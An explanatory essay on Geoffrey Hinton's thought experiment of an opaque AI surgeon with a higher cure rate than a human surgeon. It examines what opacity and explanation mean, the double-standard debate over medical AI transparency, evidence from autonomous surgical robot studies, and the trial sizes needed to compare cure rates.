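# Opaque robot surgeons and the weighing of cure rates against explanation

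## A surgeon that cures more patients but cannot explain itself

The opaque robot surgeon is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence in medicine. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, posted it on Twitter in February 2020. He asked readers to suppose that they have cancer and must choose between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and a "black box AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works" with a 90% cure rate. He then asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" *All Boxes Are Black*, a blog essay dated 27 February 2020, reproduces the full wording and two of the replies.

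A black box, or opaque system, is one where people can observe the inputs and outputs but cannot follow or usefully describe how the system gets from one to the other. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, several of the most popular kinds of machine learning, including deep neural networks, are black boxes. An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output.

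A cure rate is the share of treated patients who are free of the disease by a stated definition at a stated time. Of 100 patients, the human surgeon cures 80 and the machine cures 90, which halves the number of failures from 20 to 10. But the ten extra cures are a net figure, and the rates alone don't show which patients each surgeon would cure. The machine might cure everyone the human would have cured, plus ten others. Or it might cure all 20 patients the human would have failed to cure, but fail to cure ten the human would have cured, in which case only 70 patients would be cured whichever surgeon operated.

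Less than four months before Hinton's post, the *Harvard Data Science Review* published *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and the historian of science Joanna Radin. The article describes a conference audience choosing between a human surgeon and an opaque surgical robot, but its main subject is the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, whose organisers wanted entrants to build a complicated black box and then explain how it worked. One team broke the rules and submitted a model that people could understand without added explanation. Hinton's post presented the same choice of surgeons without the article's lesson. As We Count, a Canadian project on inclusive AI, summarises it, developers can always construct an explainable model, so nobody should resign themselves to black boxes when the stakes are high.

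Roboticists had been asking a similar question. *Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (2020), a review from the month before Hinton's post, ends with a list of open questions, including what to do if robots come to outperform people: "should we put our trust in fully autonomous medical robots?" *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes the same dilemma outside surgery, in decisions about whether further treatment can still help a very ill patient. An opaque program may predict the outcome more accurately than a doctor but, unlike the doctor, give no reasons for its prognosis.

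### What kind of machine the AI surgeon would be

Many hospitals already use surgical robots, but a surgeon controls them. In Cedars-Sinai's *What Is Robotic Surgery*, a surgeon compares the job to a puppeteer's. The surgeon sits in a corner of the operating room, looks through a viewfinder at a three-dimensional picture and moves a pair of pincer-like controls. Four robotic arms over the table, three with instruments and one with a camera, copy the surgeon's hand movements. A patient who wants to know why the robot cut where it did can ask the surgeon.

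Hinton's surgeon would have much more autonomy, meaning that it would plan and carry out much more of an operation without a surgeon's control. The American College of Surgeons described six levels of autonomy in a June 2026 article. At level 0, the human performs every function. At level 1, the robot assists while the human keeps continuous control, and at level 2, the human hands it specific tasks. At level 5, full autonomy, the robot does the whole operation. Hinton did not say where his AI surgeon belongs, but a machine with a cure rate of its own must be at or near the top.

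A learned policy would most likely take the place of the surgeon's hands in such a robot. This is a controller that engineers train from data, such as recordings of surgeons, to turn camera images and sensor readings into robot movements. In the simplest method, the engineers show a neural network a moment from a recorded operation and have it predict the surgeon's next movement. They compare the prediction with what the surgeon did, adjust the network's internal numbers slightly to shrink the error, and repeat this a great many times. During an operation, the network repeatedly takes in the live picture and puts out a movement. Nobody writes a rule for where to cut. Machine learning draws even the difference between healthy and cancerous tissue from data, to take an example from Wagner and colleagues (2022). The organisers of a debate at the Hamlyn Symposium, *The role and risks of AI in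 the future of surgical robotics*, describe a more ambitious version, the "algorithmic surgeon", in which one openly available model could pilot many different makes of robot.

Most of the writing on opaque medical AI concerns clinical decision support, in which software gives a recommendation and a health professional decides. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, stress that diagnostic software helps patients only through the doctors who read its output. A very accurate program does no good if doctors distrust it and don't use it. Hinton's robot surgeon performs the operation itself, and he gives its cure rate, whereas the literature on diagnosis usually gives a rate of correct predictions. So the gap between a correct output and a healthier patient, which worries Hatherley et al., does not arise in his case.

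### The first replies

Vicki Boykis, who works in data science, answered with a parody in which both surgeons are black boxes that cure 80% of patients. One runs on TensorFlow 1.0, an early release of Google's machine learning software, on a rented Amazon server that nobody has upgraded to Python 3. The other runs on Excel lookups, which find values in a spreadsheet table. She asked, "Do you want to live on this planet?"

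Part of the joke depends on its date. The volunteers who maintain the programming language Python had stopped supporting version 2 on 1 January 2020, about seven weeks before the exchange, and many organisations were still running it. Unsupported software gets no more security fixes and may behave differently, or stop, when something around it changes. *All Boxes Are Black* takes Boykis to mean that the real choice will probably be between two badly implemented technical solutions, both hidden behind the same opacity. Her reply also applies to the AI surgeon's cure rate, which belongs to a particular version of a program on a particular machine and can drift even if the model stays the same.

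Peter Wang, then chief executive of Anaconda, which distributes Python software for data work, objected to the premise. He wrote that if the worry is about black boxes in general, medicine is already one, since everyone who takes a pill trades off a likelihood of cure against a likelihood of complications. On this view, Hinton had described an ordinary medical tradeoff that involved an unfamiliar machine.

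*All Boxes Are Black* takes Wang's idea much further, claiming that every box is black and that the term does more harm than good. It argues that people never see all the way into a machine, a body or one another. They have only a description of what went in and what came out, which has worked so far but may stop working. The essay's practical objection is that talk of mysterious boxes draws attention away from the people who choose a machine's data and decide where to use it. The missed upgrade on Boykis's neglected server is a fair example of a problem with no mystery in it.

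### What the case stipulates

Hinton's post is two sentences long, and it works as a dilemma only if the reader grants several things:

- Both cure rates are known.
- Both rates hold for the patient who is choosing.
- The patient has no third option.
- Apart from their cure rates, the two surgeons differ only in opacity.

Comparing two surgeons' cure rates requires defining a cure, deciding how long after the operation to check for it, and making sure the surgeons treated comparable patients. A surgeon who takes the hardest cases will have a lower rate than an equally skilled colleague who turns them away. Hinton gives the rates of 80% and 90% as facts, so the reader doesn't face these problems.

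A cure rate that is correct on average can also be wrong for a particular patient. Suppose that 80 of the machine's 100 patients have a common tumour and 20 a rarer one, and that it cures 76 of the 80 and 14 of the 20. Its overall cure rate is the stated 90%, but patients with the rarer tumour have only a 70% chance of being cured by the machine. If the human surgeon cures 80% of patients with either tumour, those with the rarer one should choose the human. Rudin told Quanta Magazine (2023) that a doctor has to be able to tell whether a model fits the patient at all. In Hinton's case, the patient may assume that it does.

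Hinton leaves out several other options. An interpretable robot might do as well as the opaque one, a human surgeon might work with the machine's advice, or the machine might operate with a surgeon ready to stop it. Leaving out the interpretable robot rests on the common belief in computer science that accuracy and intelligibility are in tension. Hatherley and his co-authors cite a 2016 announcement by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which called the tension "inherent". Rudin has long disputed this belief, most directly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

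The stipulation that opacity is the only other difference means that the operations cost the same, hurt the same and carry the same complications for patients they fail to cure. It also means that someone is equally accountable for a disaster in either case. The American College of Surgeons doubts that this holds for real autonomous surgery, where liability grows more complex once no human supervises the procedure as it happens. Boykis's reply challenges the same stipulation on the grounds of maintenance because, unlike a human surgeon, a robot can stop working when a software library goes out of date.

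The thought experiment is still useful, because holding everything else equal isolates what an explanation is worth. Changing the figures even gives a rough estimate of that value. Someone who would choose a machine with a 90% cure rate over a human with an 80% rate, but would stay with the human if the machine's rate were only 82%, values having a surgeon who can explain at somewhere between two and ten percentage points of cure. But that answer has to be re-examined before it is applied to a machine for which the stipulated facts are still in doubt.

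### Four questions in one

Hinton puts the reader in the place of a patient in his first sentence and asks for a view about the law in his second, a shift that is easy to miss. A regulator and a hospital also make decisions that fall between the patient's choice and the law, and each of the four decisions has its own decision-maker and stakes.

Of the four questions, what a patient should choose is the only one that the stipulated numbers are nearly enough to answer. The patient compares a 90% chance of cure with an 80% chance and decides how much it matters to hear reasons, before or after the operation. The choice binds nobody else. Two patients with the same tumour can choose differently without either making a mistake, if one cares only about surviving and the other cares more about understanding the treatment.

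Banning AI surgeons would deny them to everyone, including patients who understand the odds and want one, while allowing them would not mean recommending them. Hinton's yes-or-no question also leaves out the options between a ban and unrestricted use. A legislature can allow AI surgeons on conditions, such as requiring a human surgeon to supervise or making the manufacturer pay for injuries without the patient having to prove fault. A person can choose the AI surgeon for herself and still want such conditions, or choose the human and still oppose a ban.

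A medical device regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, is a public body that oversees the instruments, implants, machines and software that companies sell for medical use. If a device could kill a patient by failing, it normally has to pass premarket review, in which the regulator, or in some countries an outside body that it oversees, assesses the evidence before the device may go on sale. In almost every country, selling an AI surgeon would therefore be illegal until it passed review, even if there were no law specifically about opaque AI. Reviewers also can't take the cure rate as given. They have to estimate it from tests and trials on a limited number of patients, for a use that the company has defined, and judge how far to trust the result. They can approve the machine for one kind of tumour and refuse it for another.

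After approving a device, regulators continue to monitor it through postmarket surveillance, the collection and study of data on its performance and failures once it is on sale. The data come from hospitals' and manufacturers' reports of injuries and malfunctions, and sometimes from follow-up studies that the regulator requires. A machine that cured 90% of patients in its trial may do worse in other hospitals or after an update, and regulators would find this out through surveillance.

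A hospital may decline a legal, approved device because its patients differ from those in the trial, or because the money might cure more people if spent on something else. A hospital that does buy can negotiate terms that no patient could demand. It can require a recording of every operation, kept with the version of the software that performed it, as well as warning before each update and a right to have outsiders examine the data. It can keep a human surgeon on call in case the machine stops mid-operation. It can also take Boykis's question seriously and specify in the contract who maintains the server.

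## What opacity is, and how human surgeons compare

Wang's pill, Boykis's server and Hinton's robot surgeon are all opaque, but for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not work for another. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish and Hall, 2020) collects several classifications of these reasons. The reasons that matter most for a robot surgeon are secrecy, complexity and a missing mechanism.

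Secrecy means that the maker will not show the system, often because it is a trade secret, even though an expert might be able to understand it. A regulator, a court or a hospital with a good contract can remedy this by making the maker hand over the model, its training data and its test results, in confidence if necessary.

Complexity means that people can see the whole system and still not follow it. The company may hand over a file of millions of numbers, and an engineer can repeat every multiplication that led to a cut without learning what any of it stood for. One unit in the network may respond strongly to a combination of pixel colours that matches no anatomical structure and has no name. More disclosure doesn't help here, but developers can build a simpler model, add a post-hoc explanation (an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards), or test the system on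 many cases and describe its behaviour from outside. Ordish and Hall point out that one observer can sometimes interpret a model that another cannot, so part of the difficulty may lie with the reader, in which case the remedy is a better-trained reader.

A missing mechanism means that nobody knows why the treatment works, however readable the software is. Ordish and Hall take this category from the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who describes algorithms that find explicit relationships in medical data, although the biology behind them is too complex for scientists to understand. Suppose a program's output is a plain rule to remove more tissue around the tumour if the patient has a certain blood marker. Anyone can read the rule, but only biological research could explain why it works. Until then, doctors have to rely on evidence that it does, as they do for many pills whose mechanisms are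 unknown. Hinton's surgeon, which "cannot explain how it works", is opaque mainly because of its own complexity.

### Five things an explanation might be

People who ask for an explanation after an operation has gone wrong may want any of five things:

- **A record** of what the surgeon or machine did, and when.
- **A cause** of the outcome, meaning something that would have changed the outcome if it had been different.
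- **A reason** that counts in favour of the act and might justify it.
- **A prediction** of what the same surgeon or machine would do in other cases.
- **A person who answers for it**, who has to respond to questions and bear the consequences.

Removing the gallbladder, a small pouch under the liver, is a common operation. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects the gallbladder to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon watches a camera picture on a screen, finds the cystic duct, clips it and cuts it. Occasionally the surgeon cuts the common bile duct instead, which can lead to infection, further operations and sometimes death. Major bile duct injuries happen in about 0.15–0.36% of operations, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*.

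Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, analysed 252 such injuries from medical records, X-rays and, in 22 cases, unedited video. They attributed 97% to a visual illusion and 3% to faults in technical skill. In the most common type of injury, bands of tissue held the gallbladder against the common bile duct and hid the cystic duct. When the surgeon pulled on the gallbladder, the common duct seemed to run straight into it. The surgeon then carefully cleared the duct and deliberately cut it. In 188 cases, the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting an injury, and 57 of the operative reports recorded nothing unusual.

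The 97% figure is partly an interpretation. In most cases the researchers had no video and had to infer what the surgeon saw. They also counted injuries to ducts that the surgeon never saw. But the videos they did have show how persuasive the illusion can be.

Now suppose that an autonomous robot makes the same cut. The table compares what the surgeon's account and the robot's logs would contain.

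| | Surgeon's account | Robot's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A report from memory, which may describe a routine operation | Video, instrument movements and software version, if the maker designed the robot to save them |
| Cause | Usually missing, because the surgeon did not notice the illusion | The images that came before the cut, but not what in them led to it |
| Reason | "I took it for the cystic duct, and removing a gallbladder means cutting that" | None |
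| Prediction | The surgeon's usual method, but not when the illusion will return | None, though engineers can run the same software on other recordings |
| Person who answers | The surgeon | Nobody, unless a law or contract names someone |

The surgeon's reason is a good one that rests on a false belief. It may count in the surgeon's defence, but preventing the next injury requires knowing the cause. Way and colleagues found the cause by comparing what surgeons had written with what the videos and X-rays showed. A robot would leave investigators a better record, but they could say that it had mistaken one duct for the other only if its designers had built in a step that labels the anatomy before each cut. With that step, a wrong label in the log would give investigators something close to the surgeon's reason.

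### The double-standard argument

If surgeons often can't say what caused their mistakes, it may seem unfair to demand more from a robot. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make the best-known argument of this kind. They write mainly about bail, loans and public administration, not surgery. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, who rejects the argument, reduces it to two premises:

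1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI be more transparent.

Zerilli and colleagues base the first premise on the difference between reasons and causes. They borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people can explain behaviour by physics, by design, or by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house, not a list of her brain states. Similarly, a judge gives reasons for a sentence, but nobody can inspect how the judge came to weigh one factor more heavily than another.

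Zerilli and colleagues argue that machines can give explanations at this level too. An insurer's program can list the facts that raised or lowered a driver's predicted risk, or identify a change that would have lowered the premium. So they object to a House of Lords committee's 2018 proposal that nobody should deploy AI with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. They argue that human decision-makers have never had to meet that standard.

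One objection is that the reasons given for a machine's decision may have little to do with how the machine works. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes LIME, a method that varies the inputs to an opaque system and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in output. The formula might give "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the grounds for a diagnosis of flu, but the opaque system never used that formula. Zerilli and colleagues can answer that the reasons people give are often after-the-fact guesses too.

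That answer does not refute Peters's own objection, which is that people who give a reason tend to hold themselves to it afterwards. A surgeon who tells a patient "I'll switch to open surgery if I can't see the ducts" has made a commitment, which makes her more predictable. Even a reason she invented for one decision may become the real cause of the next. A post-hoc explanation of an AI system does not constrain the system's later decisions in this way. Peters concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of AI, but that is enough to cast doubt on a premise about human decisions in general.

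### How well surgeons explain themselves

Whether the first premise is true of surgeons depends on how reliable their explanations are. Philosophers on both sides cite an experiment on "choice blindness" by the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues. As Peters describes it, participants looked at two photographs and picked the more attractive face. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

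But this was a quick judgement with nothing at stake, so it is weak evidence about a surgeon who spends days discussing with colleagues whether to operate. It is more relevant to the many small choices within an operation, which research on expert skill covers directly.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) starts from the observation that experts' knowledge becomes automatic, so they tend to omit parts of it when they describe a task. Researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency procedure that opens the airway through the front of the neck, then interviewed them in detail to recover what they had left out. According to *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, clinical experts who teach recall only about 30% of their automated decisions and strategies, and may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions. *An embodied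 cognition based model of medical experts’ tacit knowledge* gives the example of treating a brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, by filling it with tiny coils through a catheter. Doctors can't fully put into words how they choose the coils and position the catheter.

Surgeons' written reports can be wrong even about simple facts. Before cutting anything in a gallbladder operation, surgeons should reach the "critical view of safety", which means clearing away enough tissue to see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. In *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026), three expert surgeons watched videos of 279 operations. By majority vote, they found the view in 74.2% of them, but the operating surgeons had reported it in 92.5%, including 59 of the 72 operations in which the experts did not find it.

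Some of those 59 claims may reflect honest disagreement, since the experts often disagreed with one another, and some report templates assume that the surgeon achieved the view. The result still weakens Peters's argument in this setting, because surgical societies have endorsed the rule, yet surgeons' written claims to have followed it were unreliable. AI software that analysed the same videos correctly identified 62 of the 72 operations that lacked the view, but failed to recognise the view in 63 of the 207 that had it.

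The first premise is fairly convincing for the movements of an operation but much less so for the decisions around it. A surgeon usually can't explain why she moved the blade two millimetres to the left, but she can say why she recommended surgery, what she planned to remove and what would have made her stop. Colleagues can check these answers against the scans and notes.

### Does equal opacity call for equal rules?

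Hill is willing to grant the first premise but disputes the second. He argues that human opacity is stable and much the same in everyone, whereas opaque AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, with different goals. His most dramatic example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human would do. He also worries that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

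Surgeons also make ordinary errors that other surgeons can understand, such as confusing ducts that look alike. A network might fail because of something no surgeon would think to mention. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, note that even indoor lighting can affect an AI system that reads eye scans. Two equally opaque surgeons may therefore need different amounts of checking if people already know how one of them tends to fail.

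Kempt and colleagues also cite Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), who defend a higher standard for machines because people design them. People can inspect and change a machine's design in ways they can't with a surgeon's brain, and they are responsible for their design choices. In 2018, for example, an automatic system on Lion Air Flight 610 repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor reported too steep an angle, and 189 people died. Engineers needed to know that the design had let a single sensor control the response, not just that the system "believed" the nose was too high. On Günther and Kasirzadeh's view, the higher standard is only a default, which a large enough benefit from an opaque system could outweigh. Their argument gives regulators good grounds to demand design documents, backup sensors and tests, but it doesn't follow that a robot surgeon must give reasons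 for each cut.

Zerilli and colleagues concede that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people. There would be little reason to use a machine that was no better than a person, so the law might hold it to the best that it can do. Hinton's AI surgeon, which cures ten percentage points more patients, may well be accurate enough to qualify. But this is a better argument for making the manufacturer prove the 90% cure rate than for demanding explanations that the machine can't give.

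Kempt and colleagues take a middle position, and their argument is the most closely tied to medicine. They distinguish absolute explainability, which requires AI to be explainable whatever the alternatives, from relative explainability, which sets the standard by how well people explain the same kind of decision. They favour the relative view. Doctors under time pressure use rules of thumb, and afterwards they can often explain why they looked for certain evidence but can't give a full chain of reasoning from symptoms to disease. Comparing AI with an ideal doctor who always has such a chain would be a double standard.

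Kempt and colleagues do see one relevant difference between a doctor's rule of thumb and a diagnostic program. A doctor chooses to use the rule, and can drop it and order more tests, so she can take responsibility for the result. She may have no such choice about a program that produces the evidence she works from. They therefore want a higher standard for the program, but would apply it mostly before the program reaches the clinic. Independent testers would certify its accuracy and reliability, much as regulators approve drugs on their observed effects, and doctors and patients would receive information they can use, like the leaflet in a box of pills. This approach fits diagnostic software better than Hinton's robot, which has no doctor between its output and the patient, so even more would depend on the certification and on who had agreed to take responsibility for the robot.

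### What surgeons have besides explanations

Patients don't rely only on what surgeons say about themselves. Surgeons train for years under supervision, pass examinations and need a licence. Zerilli and colleagues call this kind of check accreditation and distinguish it from performance auditing, which checks whether the work is good. They think risky decisions need both, whether a person or a machine makes them. But examiners may learn less from examining a machine. If they watch a trainee perform 50 operations well, they can assume she will also recognise a gallbladder under a different lamp, but with a network someone would have to test this.

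Colleagues can also question a surgeon during the operation, and their questions can help even if she can't accurately describe how she thinks. Way and colleagues examined X-rays of the bile ducts that surgeons had taken during operations. Surgeons correctly interpreted nine of the 43 routine X-rays that showed a bile duct injury. When they took the X-ray because they already suspected an injury, they detected it in 17 of 18 cases. The comparison overstates the benefit of suspicion, because these surgeons had usually seen something odd first. Still, a nurse who asks "Are you sure that's the cystic duct?" may help just by making the surgeon doubt it. A robot would need an equivalent, such as a rule that stops it when a separate system identifies the duct differently.

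Surgeons also face sanctions, including lawsuits and the loss of their licence. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this justifies a laxer standard of transparency for people, because they think sanctions correct for bad motives, which machines don't have. The robot may have no bad motives, but the company that makes it has motives of its own and might, for example, release an update too early. Sanctions are also limited in how well they prevent surgeons' mistakes. *Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2021 review of legal claims, finds that poor performance during the operation is the most common ground for a claim, and one on which surgeons' defences succeed less often. The same review attributes many bile duct injuries to misperception rather than negligence, and although the threat of a lawsuit can make a surgeon more careful, it can't correct a misperception she is unaware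 of.

Finally, surgeons don't all make the same mistake at once, though different surgeons can make similar ones. The 22 videos that Way and colleagues studied each showed a different surgeon, and the injuries within each type were strikingly similar. But most surgeons who meet the same illusion will not be misled by it, and a second surgeon called into the room may see what the first one missed. A second copy of the same software, given the same picture, would normally make the same mistake.

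Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) warn in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that AI could introduce single points of failure into health care. If a surgeon who performs 200 operations a year picks up a bad habit that raises her failure rate by one percentage point, two more patients a year are harmed. If a faulty update does the same to a system that performs 100,000 operations a year, 1,000 more patients a year are harmed.

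## Whether a higher cure rate has been shown, and for which patients

In his question, Hinton assumes that the AI surgeon has a 90% cure rate. As of December 2026, no robot that cuts out tumours on its own has a cure rate, because published tests of autonomous surgery on soft tissue have used only animals, animal organs and artificial tissue. The closest system in hospital use is the CyberKnife, which aims radiation at brain and spine tumours while a clinician supervises. It never touches the patient, and it works on targets that bone holds still.

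### Where surgery stands on the scale of autonomy

Most of the argument about current robots concerns levels 3 and 4 of the six levels of autonomy, where level 5 is full autonomy. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, describe a level 3 robot as one that generates plans for a task and relies on a human to choose or approve one. A level 4 robot makes medical decisions itself, but a qualified doctor must supervise it.

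Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases in December 2023 and found 49 surgical robots. They put 42 at level 1, where the surgeon has continuous control, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The three at level 3 mill bone for new knees and hips, take samples from the prostate, and harvest hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical test data in their FDA records.

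Published ratings differ on these levels. Saeidi and colleagues put the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, at level 0, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 1. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, puts bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser then cuts and reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. Knowing who makes the plan and whether anyone can read it is more informative than the level. Bone milling involves a good deal of autonomy but little opacity, because software designs the cut from a scan, the surgeon approves it, and the robot follows it through a rigid material while the surgeon watches.

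Only two of the robots that Lee and colleagues found had machine learning features in their FDA submissions, for jobs such as steering the camera and taking measurements, though companies advertised such features for three more. So hospitals have some robots that carry out a step by themselves and some that use machine learning, but none like Hinton's surgeon, which would decide where to cut in a way nobody can follow. This had not changed much by September 2026, when *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that surgeons still control the operation in hospitals.

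### Stitching bowel in live pigs

In 2022, Saeidi and colleagues reported that their Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) had joined two ends of small bowel in living pigs. This is hard for a robot because bowel is soft and slippery and moves when the animal breathes, and a badly spaced stitch can let the contents leak.

STAR relied mostly on explicit planning, with a neural network to track breathing. The team put fluorescent markers on the corners of the tissue so that a near-infrared camera could find them. When the network detected a pause in breathing, the software measured the surface, generated stitching plans and discarded any that would make the tool collide with the tissue. A human operator picked one of the remaining plans. After each stitch the robot took another picture, and if the tissue had moved by more than 3 mm, it prompted the operator to start a new plan.

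On artificial bowel, STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt and spaced them more evenly than surgeons did by hand or with a da Vinci. In live operations on four pigs, STAR got 57 of 86 stitches (66%) right the first time, and the operator adjusted its position for the other 29. The operator also approved each firing of the needle for safety. A surgeon who did the same operation by hand on a fifth pig got 12 of 21 stitches (57%) right the first time. STAR took 62 minutes on average and the surgeon took 26.

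All five animals lived through the planned week. The researchers then removed the joins and raised the pressure inside them to a maximum of 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's held at that pressure, but STAR's other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons on leak-free joins. That is generous, because half of its joins failed at a fifth or less of the pressure the surgeon's withstood. But with only one pig for comparison, nobody can say how often a surgeon's joins would have failed.

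The experiment was also smaller than the count of 86 stitches suggests. The operator corrected 4 of 24 stitches in one pig and 11 of 24 in another, presumably because the animals differed in size, swelling and how well the instruments could reach. Stitches in the same pig share these difficulties, so for most purposes the sample size is four pigs.

### Gallbladders outside the body

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to Hinton's machine in *SRT-H* by training a policy on recordings of people operating. The team, based mainly at Johns Hopkins University, used a da Vinci robot on gallbladders from dead pigs. They chose the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and the artery, and divided it into 17 steps.

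Two neural networks control the robot. Every three seconds, the first takes the five latest camera pictures and outputs an instruction in English, such as "grab gallbladder". It also predicts whether something has gone wrong and, if so, outputs a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The second network takes that instruction and the camera pictures and outputs about two seconds of movement.

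The training data came from 34 gallbladders and about 17 hours of recordings, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article about the study. The article reports roughly 16,000 short labelled sequences, while the *SRT-H* project page reports about 18,000 demonstrations. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for instance with a gripper that had missed the gallbladder, and then showed how to recover.

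The researchers tested the robot on eight gallbladders that were not used in its training, and it completed all 17 steps on every one. No human took over, though people swapped the instruments and loaded new clips. ZME Science calls the trials error-free but also says that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, so "error-free" must mean that no error went uncorrected. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

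Those corrections may be the most important part of the result. If each of the 17 steps had a 99% chance of success and the robot could never retry one, it would finish only 84% of operations (0.99¹⁷). The first network picked the right next step 97% of the time, which at one instruction every three seconds would mean about three wrong instructions in five minutes. A robot can retry a missed grasp, but it can't undo a cut. In one of the team's videos, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before a correction makes it clip only one.

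The English instructions make this system less opaque than a single network would be. After an injury, an investigator could read that the robot had been on the step "place second clip on left tube", but could not read why the network treated a particular tube as the left one.

The eight successes were also at a narrower task than surgery on a living patient. An organ on a bench doesn't bleed or move with breathing, and the trials couldn't reveal later complications, such as a fever three days after surgery. The team poured on red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well even though it had not seen the dye in training. That is some evidence that a change of colour won't confuse it, but the dye, unlike blood from a wound, doesn't well up again after the robot wipes it away.

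### What 2026 added

The most widely reported operations of 2026 involved no autonomy. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals at the University of California San Diego, one by a humanoid robot with a surgeon assisting and one by two humanoid robots. It says that surgeons "guided" the robots. Despite its headline, Curl's *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (2026) states more clearly that skilled surgeons controlled the robots' movements remotely. The achievement was fitting a robot into the space where a human assistant would stand, which might help on a ship or in a small clinic.

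Other teams gave robots smaller tasks in living animals. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, from September 2026, a robot moved the camera by itself while surgeons removed kidneys from pigs.

Nothing comparable seems to exist in people yet. Nordqvist cites a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology* that describes autonomous soft-tissue surgery as being at an early stage, with the more advanced demonstrations confined to animals and to tissue outside the body. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review on chest cancer surgery, likewise reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients.

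### What eight successes prove

The robot succeeded in all eight procedures, but a much less reliable one could have done the same. A robot with a true success rate of 90% would complete all eight 43% of the time, and one with a rate of 80% would do so 17% of the time. So even if Kim and colleagues had been curing patients, eight successes would have been too few to distinguish between Hinton's two surgeons.

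The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. For eight successes in eight, the interval runs from about 63% to 100%. The lower end is 63% because a robot with that true rate would succeed eight times in a row only 2.5% of the time. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a learned policy removed the appendixes of live rabbits with three successes in four, which gives an interval from about 19% to 99%. A robot would need 17 successes without a failure to get the lower end above 80%, and 36 to get it above 90%.

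Comparisons between robots are just as uncertain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained four policies to catch the loose thread while a surgeon sews, and tested each 20 times on a silicone pad. The best caught the thread 15 times and the worst 10 times. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates, roughly 51–91% and 27–73%, overlap, so the ranking could be due to luck.

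Small samples are least useful for detecting rare disasters. If a robot caused major bile duct injuries in about 3.6% of gallbladder removals, ten times the rate for surgeons, it would still have about a three in four chance of completing eight operations without causing one. To be 97.5% confident that a robot causes a particular catastrophe in less than 1% of operations, researchers would have to see about 370 operations in a row without one.

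These calculations assume that the test cases represent future cases. Eight pig gallbladders tested in one laboratory represent, at best, other pig gallbladders tested there. The interval from 63% to 100% accounts for chance in sampling, but not for the differences between a pig's organ on a bench and a sick person.

### How many patients a trial would need

A trial that compares Hinton's two surgeons would assign patients to the robot or to a human surgeon by lot and count the cures in each group. Its designers have to choose two error rates in advance. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when there isn't one. The power, often 80%, is the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists. With these choices, the number of patients in each group is approximately

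n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates, and 7.85 comes from the choice of error rates. For cure rates of 90% and 80%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01, which gives 196 patients.

| What the trial has to tell apart | Patients in each group |
|---|---|
| Cure rates of 90% and 80% | About 200 |
| Cure rates of 82% and 80% | About 6,000 |
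| Catastrophe rates of 0.5% and 1% | About 4,700 |

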